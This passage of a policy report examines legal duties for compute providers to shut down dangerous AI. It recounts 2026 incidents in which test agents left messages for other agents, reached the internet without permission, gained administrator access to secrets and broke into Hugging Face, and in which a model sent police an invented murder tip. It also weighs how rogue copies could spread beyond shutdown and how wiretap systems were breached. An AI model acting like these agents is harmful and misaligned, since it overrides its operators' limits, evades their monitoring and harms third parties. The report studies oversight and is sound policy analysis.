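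Legal action is no faster. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules governing the US grid make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or a computing facility whose activity endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Colgan and colleagues still regard the courts as the realistic route if private firms do not act voluntarily.

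These arguments against relying on electricity companies favour a duty on data centre operators, who control the batteries and generators as well as the connection to the grid. An operator can shut down the supply in the right order, or leave the power on and stop only the machines concerned. Officials could check from outside whether it had done so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests measuring the site's power draw, taking account of its own generators, and possibly using thermal imaging. Such checks would be useful if the operator were unwilling to comply, or if an intruder had taken over its systems and was falsely reporting a shutdown.

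### How long detection took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long it takes to notice an AI system that is out of bounds.

The longest record comes from OpenAI, whose agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent left a message for other agents in a shared software store. Agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not realise what the behaviour meant.

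On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call investigated and decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had internet access again.

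Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion alone. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents first acted on its systems at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and last acted at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. They took about 17,600 actions in those four and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company found the intrusion with the help of AI and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company still did not know which model had attacked it or whose agents they were.

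OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the test runs that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and later quarantined the model weights. OpenAI stopped the first test 68 days after the first message and more than seven weeks after one of its own teams had seen something wrong.

In these accounts, the developer and the victim stopped the attack without an outside compute provider. It is hard to see how a provider could have helped Hugging Face early on, because the attack came from a swarm of short-lived virtual machines and nobody had connected it to its source until 20 July. An official who wanted to order a shutdown during those eleven days would not have known where to send the order. Once OpenAI made the connection, the host was known, but OpenAI was already stopping the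 tests itself.

A shutdown is also of little use after an act that takes only seconds, such as submitting a form. During an Anthropic test, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out tasks on randomly chosen websites when it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia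 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Outsiders have not been quicker. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes crude attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first one. Even then, it could not confidently say that the agents were OpenAI's. The government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

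These delays may not be typical, because companies rarely publish incidents that staff caught within minutes, and OpenAI's tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. Nearly all of the 68 days at OpenAI passed before the final step, which took an hour. Faster equipment that cut that step to a minute would have shortened the 68 days by less than a tenth of one per cent.

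Better monitoring would save much more time. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. It also does not apply to companies that rent out chips, which normally cannot read the reasoning of a customer's model.

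OpenAI now also requires responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, before this change, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule is strict by the standards of ordinary security work, but at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, 30 minutes would still allow about 80 more actions, and many more at the pace of the busiest day. OpenAI eventually aims to have shutdown procedures that need no human in severe cases.

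### What a duty on providers cannot reach

A provider can stop only what runs on its own machines. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that if an agent can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work.

A dangerous system could move to many places, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The sites that could host a dangerous copy are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it. A threshold such as California's would miss most of them.

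Some copies would run on other providers' servers in the same country. A legal duty could cover those providers, but each would have to find its own copy, and a warning to one would not automatically reach the rest. Copies in other countries would keep running unless a foreign government cooperated or the provider had to obey the first government's orders. Some agents might run on a company's own servers or on personal computers, with no provider to order to stop them.

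Models with public weights are the hardest case, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the companies' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. An attacker whose account a provider had closed could do the same. Somani and colleagues add that outsiders can modify such models with little oversight, which makes warning signs harder to detect. OpenAI expects models with public weights to soon have capabilities comparable to those of its own agents.

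A duty would still have some effect on public models. If a customer ran one on rented machines and it became dangerous, the provider could stop that customer, though it could not withdraw the model from everybody else.

The remaining copies matter more if no one can find them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that tracking down a rogue system that has spread could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Somani and colleagues write that containment may also fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

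The options left at that stage are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that could, in principle, be used unilaterally and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The first is a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a vast area. The second is a global internet shutdown, and the third is a specialised AI deployed against the rogue system. The first two would disable much of what hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists similar measures, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid, and says it is unclear whether they would be technically feasible.

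Few options exist between stopping a known customer and measures of this kind, so stopping a system early at a provider is more valuable, even if it works only sometimes.

### The arithmetic of many providers

A simple calculation shows how quickly the odds worsen as copies spread. Suppose that each provider hosts one copy of a dangerous system and has a 95% chance of stopping it in time, and that the providers' results are independent, so that one provider's success or failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that *n* providers all succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.95^*n*:

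- with one provider, 95%;
- with ten providers, 60%;
- with twenty providers, 36%.

With twenty providers, each one would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time to bring the overall rate back to 95%. The 95% figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured such a rate, and the incidents of 2026 suggest it could be far lower if the provider has to find the system without help.

A single weak provider can greatly reduce the chance of stopping every copy of an AI system. If nineteen providers each succeed 99% of the time and the twentieth only half the time, together they stop every copy 41% of the time. This is a serious problem for laws that exempt small companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, because the weak provider could be a small host with nobody on duty at night.

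If twenty providers each host a copy of the system and each has a 95% chance of stopping it, one copy survives on average. Whether that matters depends on the danger. If the surviving copy can spread again, the shutdown only delays the harm. If the harm depends on the amount of computing power in use, as it might in a large automated attack on many targets at once, stopping nineteen of the twenty copies would prevent most of it.

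The assumption of independence is also doubtful, and it could be wrong in either direction.

Providers may succeed or fail together. They might receive the same warning at the same time, use the same security software, or learn what to look for from the first provider's discovery. In the extreme case, where they always succeed or fail together, the chance of stopping every copy stays at 95% however many providers there are. In the other 5% of cases every copy keeps running, which is worse than when only some providers fail. A forged log or broken warning system that misled every provider would cause this.

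Alternatively, one provider's success could make another's failure more likely. An agent that loses a copy at one company might take it as a warning and move or disguise the others. In the worst case, the providers' failures never coincide, so their 5% chances of failing add up. The chance of stopping every copy would then fall to 50% with ten providers and to zero with twenty. Stopping all the copies at once would reduce this danger, but only if somebody had already located them.

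### Where a duty would help most

A shutdown duty is most useful when people know which system is dangerous and which provider hosts it, but the customer will not or cannot stop it. The remaining delay is then the time it takes to get someone to act, which a law can shorten.

Even after a victim or investigator traces Colgan and colleagues' agent to its leased machines, the firm running it might resist shutting it down, because the firm sees nothing wrong in its own logs and the agent is earning it money. A criminal who had rented chips to run a stolen model would have no intention of cooperating. A small company might have nobody available on a Sunday night, or have gone out of business while its machines were still running.

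Without a duty, the provider in these cases might hesitate for fear that a customer who turns out to be innocent might sue. A government would then have to go to court while the agent kept operating. With a duty, and an official empowered to give an order, the provider would already have staff who knew which controls to use, and they might stop the agent within minutes of the order.

A duty could also help a customer that wants to stop its system but has lost control of its own tools. OpenAI came close to this in July. Axios reports that its agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. If the agents had used that access to lock out staff, OpenAI would have needed somebody else to stop the machines. Perez argues that the means of stopping an agent should work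 independently of the agent. A cloud provider's controls run beneath the customer's software, so they are usually independent of the agent unless it has broken into the provider as well.

There is little evidence that such cases will be common. The agent on leased machines is a thought experiment, and none of the 2026 incidents closely matches it. At Hugging Face the source was unknown at first, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both willing to stop their own tests. But AI companies caused these incidents and chose to disclose them. A criminal group running a stolen model would not disclose what it was doing or agree to stop, and its provider might be the only company able to stop it.

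## What did the US law requiring wiretap-ready phone networks achieve?

In 1994 the US Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which requires phone companies to build lawful intercept into their networks. Lawful intercept means the equipment and procedures that let authorities with legal permission copy a target's communications. Like a shutdown duty, CALEA makes private companies keep a capability ready for the government to call on.

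### Why the FBI asked for the law

Officers used to need little help from the phone company to tap a phone. They found the copper wires that ran to a suspect's home and attached their own. Digital switching, mobile phones and services such as call forwarding removed that simple access point.

*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, records the evidence that the FBI gave Congress. In March 1994 the FBI's director cited 91 cases in which technology had kept investigators from fully carrying out a court order. A month later the list had grown to 183. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile networks that could handle only a limited number of taps at once. The cases describe specific technical failures, but they are a poor guide to how common the problem was because the FBI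 gathered them to support its request.

The law at the time already required carriers to help with wiretaps, but it was unsettled whether they also had to design their networks to make wiretaps possible. Similarly, almost no laws require compute providers to design their systems to allow a shutdown.

### What carriers had to build, and what Congress left out

Section 103 of CALEA requires a carrier to be able to:

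- quickly isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them, without anybody else's;
- do the same for call-identifying information, such as the numbers a customer dials;
- deliver both in a form that an agency can receive away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, with little interference to the customer's service, while protecting other people's privacy.

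A separate section required the Attorney General to publish how many simultaneous interceptions the government expected to need, so that carriers could plan enough capacity.

Congress put several limits in CALEA. The law does not let an agency dictate the design of a network or block a new service. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Carriers don't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it. The duties do not apply to private networks or to "information services", which store, process or retrieve information over a telecoms connection and include electronic messaging.

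CALEA gave the government no new power to wiretap. That authority comes from older laws, mainly a 1968 crime statute and a 1978 foreign intelligence statute, as the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) explains. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would create both the shutdown capability and the power to order its use, and give both to the same official.

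### How a lawful intercept works

An ordinary criminal wiretap needs an order from a judge, who can authorise up to 30 days of interception and extend it. The investigating agency sends the order to the carrier. Rules from the FCC, the federal telecoms regulator, require each carrier to put a senior officer or employee in charge of interceptions (*Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*, 2021). Staff need both legal authorisation and the carrier's approval before they activate an interception.

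An employee then enters the target into the carrier's system, usually from a central office. The switch, a specialised computer that connects calls, copies the target's calls, the call-identifying information or both, while the calls go through as usual. The carrier sends the copies to the agency over an ordinary phone line, an encrypted internet connection or a leased line. The agency's computers, in a "wireroom", decode, record and play back the copies.

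Section 105 of CALEA allows an interception on the carrier's premises only with "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reads this as barring law enforcement agents from activating a tap themselves. The clause was already in the bill that accompanied the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), and the final text strengthened it by requiring the employee to follow FCC regulations.

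The carrier's employee is a second check after the judge. Anyone with a forged order has to get it past someone who can call the court, and an intruder in a police computer cannot start a tap from there. But the employee can judge only whether an order looks valid, not whether the suspicion behind it is justified. The check also offers no protection if an intruder gets into the carrier's own systems, as Chinese hackers reportedly did in 2024 (Nextgov, *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*).

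CALEA made interception much faster where carriers implemented it. Previously, carrier and agency staff both had to be at the switch, and an agency could wait several weeks for data. In the 2006 audit, a New York official said his agency could now start a tap on a mobile phone within a day.

Problems with wiretaps often came from the carriers' staff. Officers on the West Coast told the auditors that carriers offered no customer service after 5 p.m. Eastern time, which is 2 p.m. in California. Some carriers cut off live taps by upgrading their switches at night without warning. In other cases, the switch could perform the interception but the technician did not know how to activate it. One carrier, however, said that about half of the faults it investigated came from agencies' inexperience with their own equipment.

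### Twelve years of cost and delay

Carriers originally had until October 1998 to comply. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment themselves. Older equipment counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay for the changes or the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it.

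Disputes over the technical standard took up most of the early years. CALEA gave industry the lead in writing it, and in December 1997 an industry group published a standard that left out several capabilities the FBI wanted. The Justice Department asked the FCC to add nine. In 1999 the FCC accepted six of them, and the industry sued. An appeals court sent four back to the FCC in 2000, and in 2002 the FCC reaffirmed all six. Qwest, a phone company, said the disputed items made up 5% of the capabilities law enforcement required.

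The regulator postponed the deadline to 2000, then granted carriers extensions to 2002 and 2004. Some carriers applied for more time, until 2006. The FBI complained about the extensions but had backed many of them in return for schedules from carriers for upgrading their switches. By the 2006 audit, the FBI had never gone to court to enforce the law. It explained that carriers were not breaking the law if they had extensions or old equipment that nobody had paid to change.

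After a decade, the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10% to 20% of landline switches, compared with about 50% of older mobile switches and 90% of newer ones. The auditors could not confirm these numbers, because no law made carriers report their progress and even the FCC did not know how many carriers there were. Five landline companies reported higher rates to the auditors, 39% for older switches and 100% for newer ones. Both sets of figures suggest that compliance came mainly with new equipment.

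Paying for software did not produce a working wiretap capability. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), the FBI spent $451.7 million on software licences and only $7.5 million on deploying, activating and testing the software. Congress took back most of the rest, leaving $5,037 in the fund. The auditors could not tell whether the licences were worth their price, because manufacturers would not disclose their costs.

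In a survey that the FBI began in December 2005, 258 carriers reported on 3,858 switches, about a fifth of the national total. Around 40% of the switches could not deliver a CALEA interception. Carriers had not installed the software on 169 of these, and had installed but not activated it on another 151. On the remaining 1,210, nearly four-fifths of the unready switches, everything was installed and active, but the staff had not been trained to use it or make it available to the police.

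Police forces also paid carriers about $250 for an ordinary wiretap and about $2,200 for one with CALEA features. Of 82 agencies that told the auditors they conducted electronic surveillance, 31 said carriers' charges limited how many interceptions they carried out.

### From telephones to the internet

Congress allowed the FCC to extend CALEA to a new service if it replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and the extension was in the public interest. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to cover broadband and internet telephony. The FCC agreed in August 2005 and gave the newly covered companies 18 months to comply.

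CALEA's exclusion of information services was an obstacle to covering broadband, because the FCC had classified broadband as an information service in separate rulings. The FCC now reasoned that broadband was a hybrid, and that CALEA applied to the part that carried data but not to the part that stored or processed it.

Universities, libraries, civil liberties groups and technology companies challenged the decision. One of them, the digital rights group EFF, argued that the government had shown no need for it, since courts had issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because several police agencies had told the auditors that they did not seek orders that they knew the carrier could not carry out.

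In June 2006 the appeals court upheld the FCC by two votes to one. The majority had to find only that the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law was reasonable, not that it was the best one. Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting, called the hybrid theory "utter gobbledygook". He argued that the law defines an information service as one delivered over telecommunications, so splitting off the telecommunications part leaves nothing for the exclusion to cover. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also objected, saying the ruling stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

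The extension did not cover private networks, nor did it cover email storage and web hosting, the services in the ruling closest to today's cloud computing. But a regulator had brought a new industry under the law without a vote in Congress, at the request of the agencies that would use the wiretaps. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to regulators' readings of ambiguous laws, so a similar extension would now be harder to defend unless Congress had clearly delegated the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act's yearly updates to its definitions would be such a delegation.

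### Did it work?

Wiretaps remain in use. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised in 2025 and 5,633 arrests resulting from wiretaps. But the number of wiretaps has fallen by 58% since 2015, and encryption now defeats far more of them.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Investigators could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
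| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

The 2015 encryption figures come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and those for 2024 from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

In 2025, investigators met encryption they could not read in 28% of authorised taps. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors submitted no data on 329 of the 1,735 taps, and leaving those out raises it to about 35%. The figures also omit foreign intelligence wiretaps and any taps that investigators never sought because they expected to get nothing readable. But a tap that meets some encryption may still produce useful calls or texts. Encryption also doesn't explain the whole fall in the number of taps, since the courts' office attributes part of the 2025 drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration having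 cleared a backlog the year before.

FBI officials were warning about lost access well before the figures supported them. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported that Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that year that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data" on the problem. The official count of such cases was tiny and falling at the time, but a decade later the warnings are much better supported.

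Carriers can meet every requirement of CALEA and still leave investigators with messages they cannot read. If two people use an app that encrypts messages on their phones, the carrier can copy only scrambled data, and the law does not require it to do more. CALEA does not cover the app's maker either, because the law excludes messaging services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology*, officials call this "warrant-proof" encryption because companies that use it say they do not hold the keys.

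The same thing had happened on a smaller scale before encryption mattered. In 2006 the FBI planned to spend its last $45 million on activating landline switches, although 88% of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2004 were for portable devices. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed interceptions, and none involved a landline. CALEA made ordinary phone taps quicker and kept them possible on digital networks, which was much of what the FBI had asked for, but it did far less to preserve access as people changed how they communicated.

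### What a shutdown duty could borrow

The rule that only the carrier's employee can activate a tap would also work well for AI shutdowns. None of the shutdown proposals explicitly includes such a rule, although the British clause would have required a secure channel for orders. But the employee would have to work much faster. A wiretap runs for 47 days on average, so investigators lose little if it takes a day to set up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged almost 4,000 actions a day. A provider would need someone on duty at all hours who could verify an order and act on it in minutes.

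Training and testing would matter more for compute providers than they did for phone companies. Police request wiretaps every year, which gives at least the large carriers regular practice, yet many switches had nobody who knew how to use their wiretap functions. A compute provider might go ten years without a shutdown order. CALEA did not make carriers prove that their systems worked, and a shutdown duty with the same omission could leave the government with equipment that nobody had ever tried. The British clause addresses this by including regular exercises.

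A shutdown duty should be cheaper and less contentious to introduce, at least for large cloud companies. Much of the argument over CALEA was about which data the carriers had to hand over, and agencies then had to buy equipment to suit the way each carrier delivered it. A shutdown sends the government nothing except confirmation that it happened. Cloud companies also already have the software to stop a customer's machines, whereas carriers had to buy or develop much of their wiretap software. Still, the AI Kill Switch Act's 90-day deadlines look optimistic given CALEA's history.

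Encryption would hinder a shutdown less than it hinders a wiretap, because a provider can switch off a machine without being able to read its contents. CALEA also declined because communications moved to services it did not cover, and a shutdown mandate would face the same problem. Most people did not adopt encrypted apps to escape wiretaps, but a criminal running a stolen model would have a strong reason to look for a provider outside the law's reach.

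## How have built-in interception systems been abused or broken into?

CALEA gave American phone networks a permanent means of copying customers' calls for police with court orders, and phone companies in other countries installed similar equipment. Intruders used one such system to tap the Greek prime minister's phone, and other intruders have copied information about court-ordered surveillance from American carriers and the FBI.

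| Break-in | What the intruders reached | For how long | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005 | Live calls on about 100 phones | About seven months | Investigators documented the method in detail, but who did it remains unproven |
| US phone and internet companies ("Salt Typhoon"), disclosed in 2024 | Vast numbers of call records, some private communications, information covered by court orders | Months at least, possibly years | Agencies confirmed the copying but published little about how far the intruders got inside the intercept systems |
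| FBI surveillance network, 2026 | Phone numbers of people under surveillance | Not public | The FBI confirmed the breach; reports of a Chinese link are unconfirmed |

### Athens: a wiretap function nobody had bought

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile company, ran its network on Ericsson switches. Ericsson's lawful intercept system had two pieces of software. One ran inside the switch and copied the calls. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court order, leaving a record that an auditor could compare with the taps actually running. *The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains that an upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone the copying software, although the company had not bought the lawful intercept option and did not have the management program. Greece had no procedure for such taps until a presidential decree specifying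 one took effect in March 2005.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of Vodafone's switches, and in October they added it to a fourth. The software used the dormant copying function to send a duplicate of each targeted call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

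The missing management program helped the intruders, because Vodafone had no list of approved taps and no reason to look for unapproved ones. An audit might have missed these taps anyway, because the intruders' software kept its list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of the switch's memory and concealed itself from routine checks.

The intruders gave themselves away on 24 January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch reported the fault automatically, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to diagnose it. On 4 March Ericsson told Vodafone that it had found unauthorised software, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. Vodafone removed it four days later, seven months after the first installation. The intruders registered their first prepaid phones only in June 2004, which is hard to reconcile with some later accounts that the tapping lasted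 ten months. The switches had regularly saved copies of their memory that contained the tapped numbers, but nobody had examined those copies.

The intruders got into the switch without the dormant function. They altered 29 separate blocks of its code, which took a degree of control that few people could have managed. With that access and skill, they might have been able to write their own call-copying function, but the ready-made one saved them the work.

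Vodafone and the Greek authorities lost much of the evidence. Removing the software almost certainly warned the intruders before police could trace the prepaid phones, Prevelakis and Spinellis write. The warning may have come sooner, because in their timeline those phones made no calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson reported its discovery. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs, and it later destroyed the visitor books for one site under its normal retention policy. The Greek communications privacy regulator fined the company €76 million, later reduced to €50 million according to the Greek research group KEDISA. Nobody has found any recordings, so we don't know how many calls anyone listened to.

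Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say in 2007 who was responsible. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) presents a detailed case against US intelligence. Greek investigators found that someone had put the SIM card from one of the prepaid phones into a phone registered to the US embassy, and they traced more than 40 calls between that phone and the embassy. In February 2015 Greece issued an international arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had worked there. The following year a prosecutor proposed that he stand trial for spying, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. Internal documents show that hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service, attacked Greek phone companies in preparation for the Games. The claim that the NSA ran these taps rests largely on an unnamed former US intelligence official.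 The CIA and the NSA declined to comment.

According to that official, the Greek government had agreed to the surveillance as protection against terrorism during the Olympics, and the NSA had promised to remove its equipment afterwards. Instead, the official said, the NSA switched the system back on and listened to Greek officials. If so, a trusted user did the spying after the reason for its access had ended, and stronger barriers against outsiders would not have prevented it. The intruders may also have had help inside Vodafone. Neos Kosmos reports that the Greek regulator concluded in 2006 that the participation of Vodafone insiders was "absolutely necessary" at some stages, although Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of insider involvement.

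Whoever was behind the Athens taps, intelligence agencies see other countries' intercept systems as worth targeting. The Intercept describes a top-secret 2012 NSA presentation on exploiting foreign lawful-intercept systems, which named Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among its countries of interest.

### What tests of American equipment found

Some of the most direct evidence about CALEA equipment comes from the US government's own testers. Landau (2020) reports in *If We Build It (They Will Break In)* that Dickie George, former technical director of the NSA division that protects government communications, told her in 2011 that the agency had found security problems with the CALEA functions "on every single switch submitted for testing". Manufacturers submitted the switches because the Defense Department would not use them otherwise (Landau 2024, *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting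 to Happen*).

This is one expert's report of what another told her. She does not say how many switches were involved, how serious the problems were or whether the manufacturers fixed them, and a tester who looks hard at any complicated product will usually find a flaw. But George had little reason to exaggerate the flaws in equipment that his own government had ordered carriers to install.

In the same year Landau, a cybersecurity professor, asked FCC staff whether their oversight of CALEA, by then 17 years old, included threat modelling, a standard way of working out how an attacker might approach a system. She spent most of the meeting trying to explain the question before the staff admitted that they had "never thought about this". The Defense Department had insisted on tests for the switches it bought, but the FCC had not considered requiring any for the rest of the country's switches,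 which it was responsible for regulating.

Researchers found further weaknesses in the published designs. In 2005 the computer scientist Matt Blaze and his students showed how to make wiretapping equipment record the wrong dialled numbers, or register no call when one was taking place. That finding mainly concerns the reliability of wiretap evidence. Landau was more worried by the industry standard for CALEA switches, which did not require anyone to prove their identity before accessing the channels that carried intercepted calls and call data. In 2010 Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, found that the design in Cisco's public specifications for intercepting internet traffic allowed unauthorised people to intercept communications. Several internet providers had already adopted it.

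These analyses show that break-ins were possible, but Landau does not connect any of the flaws to a known break-in. She, Blaze and their colleague Steve Bellovin explained why such flaws might persist. A company's normal business doesn't depend on its wiretapping software, so it has little reason to pay for high-quality engineering. Few well-meaning outsiders see the software and report its faults, and criminals and spies will keep quiet about any they can use.

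### What the agencies confirmed about Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American internet providers. In October it added that the hackers might have reached the systems that carriers use for court-authorised wiretaps. The security writer Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, noted the tentative wording and suspected that the hackers had got in through one of the intermediary companies that handle wiretap requests for carriers.

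The FBI and CISA gave the first detailed official confirmation in a joint statement on 13 November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. They had compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied "certain information" that American law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

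The agencies' wording establishes that the hackers obtained information about surveillance, but not where that information was held. A carrier might keep it in its intercept equipment, in its legal department's files or with a contractor. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) went further, reporting from a briefing by FBI and CISA officials that the hackers had accessed the environment in which carriers carry out wiretaps under CALEA. Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), likewise wrote that the FBI had confirmed the copying of selected information on wiretap systems.

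It is less certain that the hackers used the intercept equipment to listen to calls. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* reports that access to the carriers' systems let the hackers directly target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. Cantwell's letter quotes US officials as saying the hackers could "record phone calls at will". Intercept equipment could have given them that ability, but so could deep enough control of the ordinary network. The November statement lists the compromised communications and the copied court-order information as separate findings and doesn't say one led to the other.

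Critics of CALEA have made stronger claims. Landau wrote in November 2024 that the breach "almost certainly" happened because of the law, though she acknowledged that no technical details had come out. By August 2025 she said the hackers had reached "the database of wiretap targets", according to JED's *Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Government Vulnerabilities Following Salt Typhoon Attack* (2025). She argued that China would have learned which Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean spies the United States had discovered and which it had not. If she is right about the database, the loss is severe, because a spy service that knows which of its agents are being watched can withdraw them or feed them false information. The agencies have confirmed only that the hackers copied "certain information".

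The intrusion also lasted a long time. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) describes a multi-year campaign against dozens of telecoms companies worldwide. US investigators began looking into it in the late spring and early summer of 2024, and in December said they had not entirely removed the hackers. In June 2025 Cantwell asked the heads of AT&T and Verizon for documents showing that they had dealt with the intrusion, but by November she had received none. An FBI official said in February 2026 that the group was probably keeping the stolen data indefinitely, and that the bureau did not know exactly what China intended to do with much of it.

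### Did the wiretap law make the damage worse?

Officials describe the Salt Typhoon hacks as a campaign in which wiretap systems were one target among many. Fortune (2024) reported that US officials believed the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information. Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division described "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate" collection of call records, according to CyberScoop (2025). In its draft order *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC concluded that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. An FBI official told CyberScoop that sophisticated tools such as previously unknown flaws were "not what we saw in Salt Typhoon".

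This is good evidence about how the hackers got in. It indicates that repealing CALEA would not have kept them out, and that they would still have found the call records, because carriers collect those for billing.

The law still affected what the hackers could find once inside. A carrier with no built-in intercept would also receive court orders and keep some record of them, but Landau argues that CALEA and the way carriers implemented it concentrated this information and made it easier to reach. Government rules let carriers deliver intercepted calls over the internet instead of over leased lines, which are easier to secure than the internet. Automation removed people from much of the process. Mobile carriers flag customers under surveillance in a central database that covers hundreds of thousands of subscribers. Smaller carriers often rely on intermediary companies to handle the work,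 so a break-in at one of those companies could expose several carriers.

Blaze made a similar point to a congressional committee in April 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that a wiretap once required a person to be present but no longer does, and that companies now configure and manage their switches remotely, often over the internet. If he is right, meeting CALEA's requirement that an employee start each tap may now take little human attention, and an intruder who controls the software could bypass it.

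A breach at Google suggests that surveillance records attract spies even where no wiretap mandate applies. In 2013, Landau notes, the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the company's servers several years earlier and reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets. Google still had to answer court orders, and it had kept the results in one place. The danger therefore comes partly from the mandate and partly from storing a valuable list on an unsecured network.

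### The breach of the FBI's own network

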